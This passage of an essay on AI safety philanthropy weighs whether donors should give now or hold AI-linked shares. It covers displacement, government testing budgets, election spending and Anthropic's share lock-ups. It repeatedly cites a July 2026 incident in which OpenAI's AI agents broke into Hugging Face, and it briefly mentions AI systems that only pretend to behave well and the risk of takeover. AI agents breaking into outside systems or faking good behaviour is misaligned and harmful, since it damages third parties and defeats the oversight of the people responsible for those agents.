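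In the second equilibrium, visible incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond by putting more effort into safety. Incidents then become less frequent, people worry less, and the effort falls again. The author compares this to a thermostat. A donor who prevents incidents may therefore also prevent the response those incidents would have caused.

The post's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into a company that hosts AI models. The author thinks the incident greatly strengthened the commercial case for safety and security. Before it, companies had little business reason to do work relevant to the most serious risks, so donations displaced less of the companies' own spending. If that is right, displacement has grown with recognition, and k has fallen further than it would have from saturation alone.

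The post doesn't treat all safety work alike:

| Work | How much would others replace it? |
|---|---|
| Making current models behave safely | Mostly, because companies need this to sell their products. |
| AI control, which limits the damage an untrustworthy model can do | Uncertain. It matters greatly once models are dangerous enough, but used earlier it may prevent useful warnings. |
| Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour | Uncertain. They raise awareness, but may also catch problems before anyone outside the company notices. |
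| Ambitious research on aligning far more capable AI | Little, because it has less commercial use now and prevents few visible incidents. |
| Methods for verifying an AI treaty | Little, for similar reasons. |
| Policy advocacy | Little, although companies may respond by lobbying more. |

The author recommends funding policy advocacy and treaty verification, and argues that both are much shorter of money than technical research. On lobbying, the author argues that even if companies could cancel out the advocates' progress, they would have to spend money to do it, probably far more than the advocates had spent. The author gives no data for this.

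These distinctions matter more to a hedger than an average across the whole field. Someone who plans to pay for ordinary model testing once AI progress becomes obvious may find that the laboratories already do it. Research on treaty verification is less likely to be covered already, though other donors who have read the same argument could still give it all the money it can use.

### Does preventing small incidents achieve anything?

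The author even suggests that work that prevents warning signs may be mostly useless, and perhaps a little harmful, until AI systems can take over the world. After that point, inadequate safety might lead directly to a takeover instead of another warning. The author hopes that some large but contained incidents will happen before then and lead governments to agree to a treaty.

How much of a donor's work is wasted depends on how strongly other people react. Suppose a project removes one unit of visible incidents, and other people do one unit less safety work for every unit by which incidents fall. As they cut back, some incidents return, which leads them to restore part of their effort. In the end, half of the project's benefit is lost. If they reacted nine times as strongly, nine tenths would be lost.

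Displacement would be complete only if everyone kept adjusting until incidents returned to a fixed level they were willing to tolerate. The author accepts that this adjustment is slow and uneven and that governments may do too little or too much. According to the post, OpenAI's safety effort had fallen below the equilibrium before the Hugging Face incident. Early work can therefore do good before other people's effort catches up.

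One break-in that frightened companies is good evidence that a dramatic event can raise safety spending, but it is much weaker evidence that ten minor failures would have done the same, or that preventing them would have led companies to spend less.

The best reply is that incidents lead people to work on the problems they can see. The post itself says that the thermostat settles where safety effort seems adequate, and that actual safety may be much worse, for example if AI systems only pretend to behave well. After an embarrassing failure, a company may fix the visible behaviour but not its cause. A donor who had funded research into the cause would then have paid for work that the incident wouldn't have prompted. On this view, the important question is whether a project makes systems safer or only makes their failures less visible.

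Some of the work that prevents small incidents also prepares people for larger ones. The author would prefer laboratories not to use control methods yet, but admits not knowing how long they take to put in place or when AI will become dangerous enough to need them. The author thinks that could happen soon, so waiting would be risky. Another forum user, in a dispute about safety teams at laboratories, argued that control or makeshift alignment techniques might work long enough for AI to automate the most important safety research. The techniques would then be worth having even if they also reduced the number of warnings.

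The claim therefore seems right for work that only reduces visible failures in today's products. It is weaker for research that people will still use when the systems are more dangerous, and it leaves out the harm the incidents themselves do.

Safety gains can also disappear if developers use them to move faster. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes developers who will accept risk up to a threshold that may be far too high for society. If research brings the risk just below that threshold, they may release a system they would otherwise have held back. The donor's money then reduces the risk less than it seemed to, even though no other funder has spent less.

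### Could large funders move their money earlier?

If everyone can see that safety money will lose value, large funders have a reason to spend more now. That would lower the value of an extra dollar today and raise the value of one later, until the two were equal. A small donor would then gain little by giving early.

The objection came up in the comments on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025). Jeff Kaufman expected employees of the AI lab Anthropic to give away large sums within a few years, so he thought he should give more immediately. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If he had $200,000 and gave it all this year instead of half each year, the $100,000 he moved would add 9% to this year's budget instead of 1% to next year's.

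With the illustrative exponent of 0.3, giving the whole $200,000 this year would do about 60% more good than splitting it evenly, and nearly five times as much good as giving it all next year. Kaufman had learned this from experience, and wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, before the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

Vasco Grilo replied that the largest funders should already have moved money from the years when it does the least good to the years when it does the most. He put funding connected to effective altruism at about $900 million a year, so a tenfold rise would mean $9 billion, or 3% of the $300 billion valuation suggested for Anthropic at the time. Grilo accepted that funders might have predicted the new donations badly, but he would have been surprised if they were so wrong that an extra dollar did much less good in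 2026 than in 2025.

Grilo appears to have made the same argument about the AI safety grants of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. If the foundation thought its last dollar would do more good in 2025 than in 2029, it should bring some of its 2029 spending forward. Another commenter answered that the foundation seemed to have too few people to assess grants, especially technical ones, so outsiders who knew of good projects could still do more by giving early. The reply was that the foundation should also be spending the right amount on hiring. Anyone who expects its grants to become less effective therefore implies that it has made a mistake.

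This is a good reason to doubt a large, predictable fall in value. But it doesn't imply that k will be 1, because money held back can earn a return. If the values in the earlier worked example apply after foundations have adjusted their plans, those holding the ordinary asset would stop moving spending earlier once k reached about 0.42, since spending and waiting would then do equally well.

At that value of k, holding the AI-linked asset would do 2.33 units of good and spending now would do 1.75, so hedging would still be better. If the foundations held the AI-linked asset themselves, they would hold money back until k fell to 0.30, and a small donor would then gain nothing by copying them. This case may be more realistic if the main safety funders already have much of their wealth in AI companies.

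Funders can also move only the money they control. Suppose the field would spend $1 million before recognition and $10 million after it, and a foundation with foresight controls $2 million of the later sum. If the foundation spends its $2 million early, the totals become $3 million and $8 million. Ignoring investment returns, k rises from 0.20 to 0.50. It rises no further because the remaining late money will come from people who don't have it yet or don't see the need to hurry.

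New money is hard to predict. When Kaufman wrote in December 2025, the median date on a prediction market for Anthropic's stock market listing was June 2027. Dickens gave a 30% chance of a listing by the end of 2028, a 20% chance of a later one and a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list. He also thought the effective altruism community had relied too heavily on money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed after a massive fraud.

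A foundation facing such odds would be unwise to spend as if the new donations were certain, because if they never came, it would have nothing left for later years. It might sensibly spend only part of its money early, but then the value of a dollar would fall sharply if the donations did arrive. Even good planning can keep the value of money level only on average across the possible futures, and most of the new money may appear in the fast world.

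Some future donors know they will give but can't yet, because their wealth is in shares they can't sell. A private company can let its employees sell some shares before it goes public, and a commenter on Kaufman's post noted that OpenAI employees had recently sold $6.6 billion of theirs. But some may still give slowly once they have cash. Another commenter said he would spread a windfall over several years to get the most from the yearly limit on tax deductions. A third doubted that many young people who became rich would give as much as they had intended.

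Funders may also disagree about how much the future matters. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders who support the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until a certain date, and the patient funder pays for everything after that. The impatient funder can use up its money early because the patient one will cover the later years.

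No single level of value across the years would satisfy both funders. The patient one thinks too much money goes out early, while the impatient one prefers it that way. Real donors differ in this way too. In a survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 44% of the 377 people who answered the relevant question did not discount benefits for coming later, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more.

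Finally, new donors may have different aims. David Manheim commented under Kaufman's post that Anthropic's listing probably wouldn't help people who want to pause AI development. He expected much more money for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. A donor who supports interpretability therefore has a reason to give before the new money arrives. That money may never compete with a gift from someone who supports a pause, even if a foundation makes its interpretability grants earlier.

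## How much have governments, laboratories and established funders added so far?

The argument against hedging starts from the premise that new funders will enter AI safety once people recognize that AI is a serious matter. Many people in the United States had recognized this by November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Yet the British and American governments had added almost nothing to the budgets of the bodies that test AI models. The largest new sums went into American elections, and nearly half of that money came from a group that opposes strict regulation.

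### What funders have announced, budgeted and spent

A government can announce one sum, budget another and spend a third. Most of the figures below are announcements or budgets, not final accounts.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | British government, for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Announced |
| July 2023 | OpenAI, for research on controlling superintelligent AI | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then | Announced |
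| 2023 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | About $46 million | Grants, outside estimate |
| Fiscal 2024 | US AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | $10 million | Budget |
| May 2024 | EU AI Office | More than 140 staff | Planned |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy, for one call for technical research | About $40 million | Announced |
| Fiscal 2025 | US centre | $10 million | Budget |
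| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million | Grants recommended |
| 2025/26 | UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Budget |
| Fiscal 2026 | US centre | Up to $10 million | Budget |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers | Moved to security, reliability and privacy |
| 2026/27 | UK AI Security Institute | £60 million | Planned budget |
| Fiscal 2027 | US centre | Not settled by November 2026 | |

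The table has gaps. The EU figure is a headcount for an office that also promotes the use of AI, and only one of the office's original five units dealt with safety. The laboratories don't publish accounts showing their annual spending on safety.

Established foundations were paying for safety work well before 2026. Much of their money is therefore part of the starting level, not a response to recognition. The 2023 figure for Open Philanthropy is an estimate by Stephen McAleese, who has tracked funding in the field. In early 2025, the foundation expected to spend nearly as much in five months on a single call for proposals. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest its spending was already growing more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, also supports some work outside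 AI.

### Public budgets for testing AI

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies ways to make them safer. The British science and technology ministry allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million, 9% less, for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. The ministry says the money is to "maintain current operations" and warns that actual spending may differ from these figures.

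By June 2025, the UK government had settled on £240 million over four years for the safety institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the money came from a £2 billion budget for the national AI plan, which also set aside up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit. The institute therefore gets 12% of the plan's budget, and less than half of the new unit's maximum.

The institute also pays outside researchers, so it can compete directly with private donors. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. A donor who supports the same kind of research would benefit from knowing which applicants the institute turned down.

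The American centre is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure may overstate its budget. The statement that accompanied the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, allows "up to" $10 million for the centre out of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

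Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The budgets above imply a funding ratio closer to eight, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

In April 2026, members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The White House had just proposed cutting NIST's budget and taking about $707 million from the agency that protects civilian computer networks (Government Executive, *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*, 2026). The same proposal offered more money for AI itself.

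### Did the incidents of summer 2026 bring in money?

Congress was already considering more money for the centre before the July attack. In late June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and allow it $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know how much the centre would need.

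At a hearing the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Obernolte said the incident showed how urgent the centre's work was. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money, but said the government struggles to hire people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more in private companies. A larger budget might therefore take time to produce more testing.

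If the bill becomes law, it will only permit the spending. Congress must provide the money separately, and by November it hadn't. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reported that federal spending would stay at the previous year's level until 11 December. Some Democrats wanted to delay the full budget until January, when they would control both chambers. The centre could therefore wait at least five months after the attack for any increase.

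The Senate's draft budget gives little sign of an increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for the centre. NIST received $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, but the two totals may not cover the same items, so the lower figure isn't clear evidence of a cut.

The administration did give the centre more attention. It changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported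 in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

None of this helped outsiders learn what the centre had found. Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, and that neither the AI companies nor the rest of government had a legal duty to follow its advice. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The American government isn't publishing test results, so a donor can still add something by paying for independent tests and publishing what they find.

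Governments can recognize that AI matters and still spend very little on making it safer. The US government proposed much larger sums for building and using AI. On the day of the July hearing, it pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration's defence request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). That $46 billion, which Congress hadn't approved, was 4,600 times the testing centre's annual budget.

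### How the laboratories responded

Companies can move staff much faster than legislatures can pass budgets. After the attack, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, the transfer is worth $75 million a year. That is more than seven times the American centre's budget and close to the British institute's.

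But most of this work has an obvious business purpose, so Anthropic might have paid for much of it anyway. The transfer of engineers is good evidence that an incident can raise a company's spending on security, but not that it can raise spending on research into controlling far more capable systems. Anthropic could also move the engineers back to product work once concern about the incident fades.

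OpenAI's record shows why promises and spending should be listed separately. In 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also a promise, voluntary and without legal force. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. If they keep it, they will have to pay for audits, and the auditors may recruit from the same small group of specialists as charities and governments. Donors who support independent testing could then see salaries rise before the amount of useful testing does.

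### Money in the 2026 elections

The clearest case of new funders arriving is in American politics. They gave mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and national rules that would override state AI laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First began a few months later to support stronger safeguards.

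| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $15 million for him | More than $8 million against him |

These were the best totals available soon after the November vote, but other counts differ. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker left out races such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent more than $2 million, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

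Leading the Future also shows that announced funding can differ greatly from spending. It said it had $140 million committed at the start and, according to Stan, had just over $20 million left at the end.

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's policy arm, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reported that the group may use the money for policy work and public education, but not to help or oppose candidates. The $40 million therefore shouldn't count as Public First's election spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC in the network, and Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter.

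The second $20 million came the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's stated reason was that AI models, including its own Claude Mythos, were becoming much more powerful and so more dangerous if misused. The gift is therefore better evidence of a response to AI progress than to the attack.

Much of the election money went into one Democratic primary for Congress, where Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

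Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks then largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election. Just before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to close general election races. Leading the Future put most of its later money into safe seats, so its high success rate is weak evidence that its spending changed any results. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though the state is strongly Republican.

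### When opponents spend money too

Safety research usually has no opponents who pay to undo it, but advocacy does. A simple model shows how their money can make an advocate's extra dollar either more or less valuable. Suppose advocates spend *x*, opponents spend *y*, and the advocates' chance of winning is

x / (x + y).

The gain from an extra dollar is then y / (x + y)², where x is the advocates' spending and y is their opponents'. If advocates spend $10 million and opponents spend $1 million, the advocates have a 91% chance of winning, and another $1 million adds only 0.8 percentage points. If opponents also spend $10 million, another $1 million adds 2.4 points. If opponents spend $90 million, it adds 0.9 points, because the advocates are too far behind for a small sum to help much.

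In this model, opponents' spending raises the value of an advocate's extra dollar until both sides have spent the same amount, and lowers it after that. But opponents may also respond to new advocate spending by spending more themselves. If each side starts with $10 million and opponents match an extra $1 million from advocates, the advocates' chance of winning stays at 50%. If opponents add only $500,000, advocates gain about half as much as they would if opponents added nothing.

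Waiting is worse for a donor when spending grows on both sides. If each side's spending rises from $10 million to $100 million, an extra $1 million adds only about 0.25 points. The value ratio, k, is then about 0.10, whereas the earlier saturation formula gives 0.20 for a tenfold rise in spending. The smaller gain may still be worthwhile if the laws at stake have become more important.

Leading the Future spent less than Public First overall and about half as much on the Bores race, so the midterms don't show opponents matching advocates dollar for dollar. The totals also don't support the September 2026 forum post's claim that companies would probably have to far outspend advocates. Leading the Future's attack on Bores mobilized AI safety advocates, and Brockman then backed out of giving it another $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected.

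Public opinion probably mattered more than either network's money in many races. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race, backed state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders opposed, even after the group had spent heavily to support him.

Opponents of regulation also have an easier task after the election. A federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who won't veto it, and opponents can block it at any of these stages. Money for advocacy may achieve little until a bill is close to 60 votes, when it may achieve a great deal. The new Congress will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led work on AI laws in California and Colorado, so money for drafting bills and building support could now do more than it did before the election.

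### What happened to pandemic money

Public health funding before Covid-19 offers a longer record of how governments spend after a danger becomes obvious. After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, the American government gave state and local health departments more than $900 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By fiscal 2020, funding for the main programme had fallen to $675 million.

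The United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19 in January 2020. Less than seven weeks later, the president signed an emergency law that provided $8.3 billion, and far larger spending laws followed. Governments can spend quickly in a crisis, but most of this money paid for treatment, vaccines and economic relief in a pandemic that had already begun.

Money to prevent the next pandemic came much more slowly. In September 2021, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years. The following year it asked for $88 billion over five years, but Congress didn't provide it. The programme for state and local health departments rose to $735 million by fiscal 2023, 9% more than in 2020. Consumer prices rose about 18% in the same period, so the programme could buy less than before the pandemic. In June 2023, Congress took back roughly $27 billion of unspent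 Covid money.

If Covid-19, which killed more than a million Americans, didn't produce a lasting rise in this preparedness budget, a computer break-in like the Hugging Face attack is unlikely to do so on its own. But an AI disaster might lead to emergency spending within weeks. That money would probably go first to whatever had just gone wrong, and it would come too late to help if nobody could reverse the disaster.

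### Who has arrived, and what they pay for

The laboratories responded fastest, moving staff within weeks. Political donors built two large networks in just over a year. Governments have been slowest, and Britain's plans for the rest of the decade would shrink its institute. These differences in timing weaken the claim that everyone's money arrives at once. For example, a donor who sold AI shares in autumn 2026 could still have paid for public testing before the American government expanded its own.

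The new money has also gone mainly to company security and elections. Little of it clearly funds methods of verifying an AI treaty or ambitious research on aligning far more capable AI. Donors who plan to fund those fields have less reason to expect k to fall, although donations from people made rich by AI companies could still change that.

Even a large rise in American public spending might have a limited effect. If Congress gave the testing centre the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants, the American and British bodies would together have about $180 million instead of $90 million, at $1.30 to the pound. By the earlier saturation table, doubling the money for this kind of testing would lower k to 0.62, or to 0.31 if each donated dollar also began to displace 50 cents of other spending. In the worked example, hedging would still be barely better than spending now even at 0.31.

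## Do AI holdings pay out before or after the money is most useful?

The third premise of the argument against hedging is that AI-linked assets make most of their gains when AI progress becomes obvious, just as other funders arrive. Anthropic's value rose earlier, growing more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the midterm elections or any large increase in public money for safety. But few shareholders could sell much during that rise, and many will become free to sell at the same time in 2027.

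### Why share prices can move first

Share prices reflect expected profits, so AI shares can rise years before governments pay for safety work. The payoff comes too late only if investors are as slow as everyone else to recognize AI progress, or if something stops the donor from selling.

Investors may buy Anthropic's shares because businesses are paying for Claude, even if they don't share a donor's worries about AI or believe that it will transform the world. The company's annualized revenue reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Even so, its share price depends mostly on growth that hasn't happened yet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reported that in late November the company was valued at about 40 times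 its sales over the previous year.

### What interest rates suggested in 2023

In January 2023, investors as a whole didn't seem to expect transformative AI soon. *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023) looked for signs of that expectation in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. If many investors expected either outcome, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

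Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. The second possibility would have helped a hedger, because AI shares would have been cheap until other investors caught up.

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by the same three writers, defends their use of interest rates. One reader objected that traders can profit from correcting the price of a share, but not from finding out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. If that is right, share prices may respond to news about AI even when interest rates don't.

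Higher interest rates could also hurt a hedger. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expect transformative AI, companies that own the technology should become more valuable, but companies whose profits lie far in the future should lose value. An AI laboratory may belong to both groups. At an interest rate of 3%, $100 of profit due in 20 years is worth about $55 today, but at 6% it is worth only $31. Expected profits would have to rise by more than three quarters just to offset the higher rate. If everyone recognized AI progress at once, AI shares might therefore rise less than a hedger hoped.

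Long-term interest rates still hadn't given a clear signal by September 2025. That month, Halperin said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that real rates weren't particularly high (*What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, 2025). Interest rates were rising in November 2026, but inflation and heavy borrowing can also raise them. The value of AI companies changed much more than interest rates did.

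### Anthropic's value and the events of 2026

Anthropic's value rose from less than $20 billion in mid-2024 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales in Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports values of $183 billion in September 2025 and about $350 billion two months later. A funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The table lists these values alongside political events.

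| Date | Anthropic's value | Political events and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Leading the Future had launched the month before. |
| November 2025 | About $350 billion | |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First Action. |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | |
| June 2026 | | A House committee advanced a bill allowing the American testing centre $20 million a year. |
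| July 2026 | | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| September 2026 | | AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. |
| Early November 2026 | $1.2–1.3 trillion, by investors' estimates | Democrats won the midterms, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. |
| 18 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion at the listing price | Congress still hadn't given the testing centre a larger budget. |

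Anthropic's value doubled about three times between September 2025 and the listing. Roughly four fifths of that growth, measured in doublings, had happened by May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. In this case, investors moved first, companies and voters followed, and governments had still spent little by November. Some specialist donors moved before most investors. Coefficient Giving was funding AI safety before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

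Public recognition may even have lowered Anthropic's price. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company could be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. They cut their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, two days after the midterms. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* lists a possible crackdown by a Democratic Congress and growing public hostility to AI among investors' worries. Investors were also worried about the industry's debts, so politics explains only part of the fall, if any. But a donor who waits for voters to take AI seriously can't assume that the shares will still be rising by then.

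This is one company's history, and most donors couldn't buy its shares before November. Shares in listed chip makers and technology companies can perform differently, and their owners can sell them on any trading day.

### When could Anthropic's shareholders sell?

A high valuation doesn't help a charity until somebody can sell shares or give them away. Anthropic's staff had a few early chances. In May 2025, the company offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by people who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that the price was based on a valuation of $61.5 billion.

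In February 2026, current and former Anthropic employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, which gave hedgers a chance to get money early. Someone who had held shares since the spring of 2025 could sell after the company's value had risen about sixfold, five months before the Hugging Face attack. But $6 billion was only 1.6% of Anthropic's value at the time, and staff may not have wanted to sell even that much, since Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers.

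The listing gave employees a larger but slower way to sell their shares. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL.

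The founders must wait longer, generally until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or a year has passed, whichever comes first, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They may transfer up to 29% of their shares from about May 2027. As an exception, Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares at the listing to the banks that ran the sale.

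Anyone who has to wait to sell is exposed to changes in the share price in the meantime. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the listing price of $83 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). In a study of 32 of the biggest listings, more than half the shares lost at least 50% at some point in their first year (cited in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026).

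### How much value could a safety dollar lose before waiting stopped paying?

In December 2025, donors were debating whether to give before Anthropic's employees did. That month, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $300 billion. Its listing price implied $1.5 trillion, five times as much. A donor with $100 of shares in December would have had about $500 of shares in November. Waiting did more good than giving in December only if each safety dollar kept more than a fifth of its value (k above about 0.2).

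That figure overstates the benefit of waiting, because a company's valuation can grow faster than its share price. When a company sells new shares, the cash it raises increases its valuation without making each old share worth more. For example, the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 included $65 billion that investors had just put in, according to SmartAsset. The existing shares were worth about $900 billion.

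Anthropic raised roughly another $105 billion by selling new shares at the listing and in a private sale alongside it. If the $1.5 trillion valuation includes that money, subtracting it along with the earlier sum cuts the gain since December from 5 times to about 4.3 times and raises the break-even value of k to 0.23. The February funding round and new shares promised to staff would raise it slightly more. If Anthropic was already worth $350 billion in December, as Business Standard's figure suggests, the break-even is about 0.27.

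The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares shows a similar gap. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when Anthropic's latest valuation was $380 billion. At the listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, about three times as much, although the company's valuation had nearly quadrupled. This gap may be partly because the earlier figure relied on a rough estimate of what the founders owned.

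Delay matters more than dilution. If the shares lost half their value before a donor could sell, the gain since December would fall to about 2.2 times, and waiting would be worthwhile only if k were above 0.46.

These break-even points also rely on hindsight. In December 2025, nobody knew the shares would rise so much. A donor deciding then had to account for the chance that they would fall, which raises the break-even points.

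On the saturation curve used earlier, a k of 0.23 corresponds to total spending growing about eightfold, if donors don't displace each other's money. Coefficient Giving, the largest established funder, had grown far less than that by the listing. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice its 2025 total, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that roughly half was a one-off increase for global health charities. A donor who could sell at the listing would therefore probably have done better by waiting, but someone who can't sell until spring 2027 may find more competition.

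### Shareholders cash in together

People who hold the same shares get richer at the same time, so when the shares pay out, new money enters the field. For example, restrictions on up to 3 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $250 billion at the listing price, will lift on a single date in spring 2027, no later than about mid-May. Many of these shares belong to outside investors who may give none of the money to charity, but some belong to employees who plan to donate.

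Suppose the existing safety funders hold half their money in AI shares and half in cash. If the shares rise fivefold, their total money triples and, on the earlier curve, k falls to 0.46. If they hold only AI shares, their money grows fivefold and k falls to 0.32. In that case, a donor whose $1 of AI shares had grown to $5 would still do about 1.6 times as much good with it as with the original dollar.

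On this curve, hedging still helps when existing funders share a windfall, because their holdings grow faster than each dollar loses value. The hedge can fail if the same rise in share prices creates major donors who previously gave little. If total spending grows twentyfold while the shares rise fivefold, each dollar the hedger invested becomes $5, but that $5 does about 60% as much good as the original dollar would have done before the rise. Anthropic's founders and employees could have this effect, since their new wealth is large compared with what safety donors used to give.

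TNW warns that money for independent checks on AI companies will shrink if those companies' shares fall. If AI shares lost 80% of their value, total funding from the funders with half their money in those shares would drop by 40%, and each remaining safety dollar would do about 43% more good. A donor who kept some money in other assets could then pay for work that those funders had planned to support.

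### How much of the new money will go to AI safety?

The sums promised to charity are enormous, but very little of the money has a fixed connection to AI safety.

| Source | Approximate value | Share for AI safety | When the money could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
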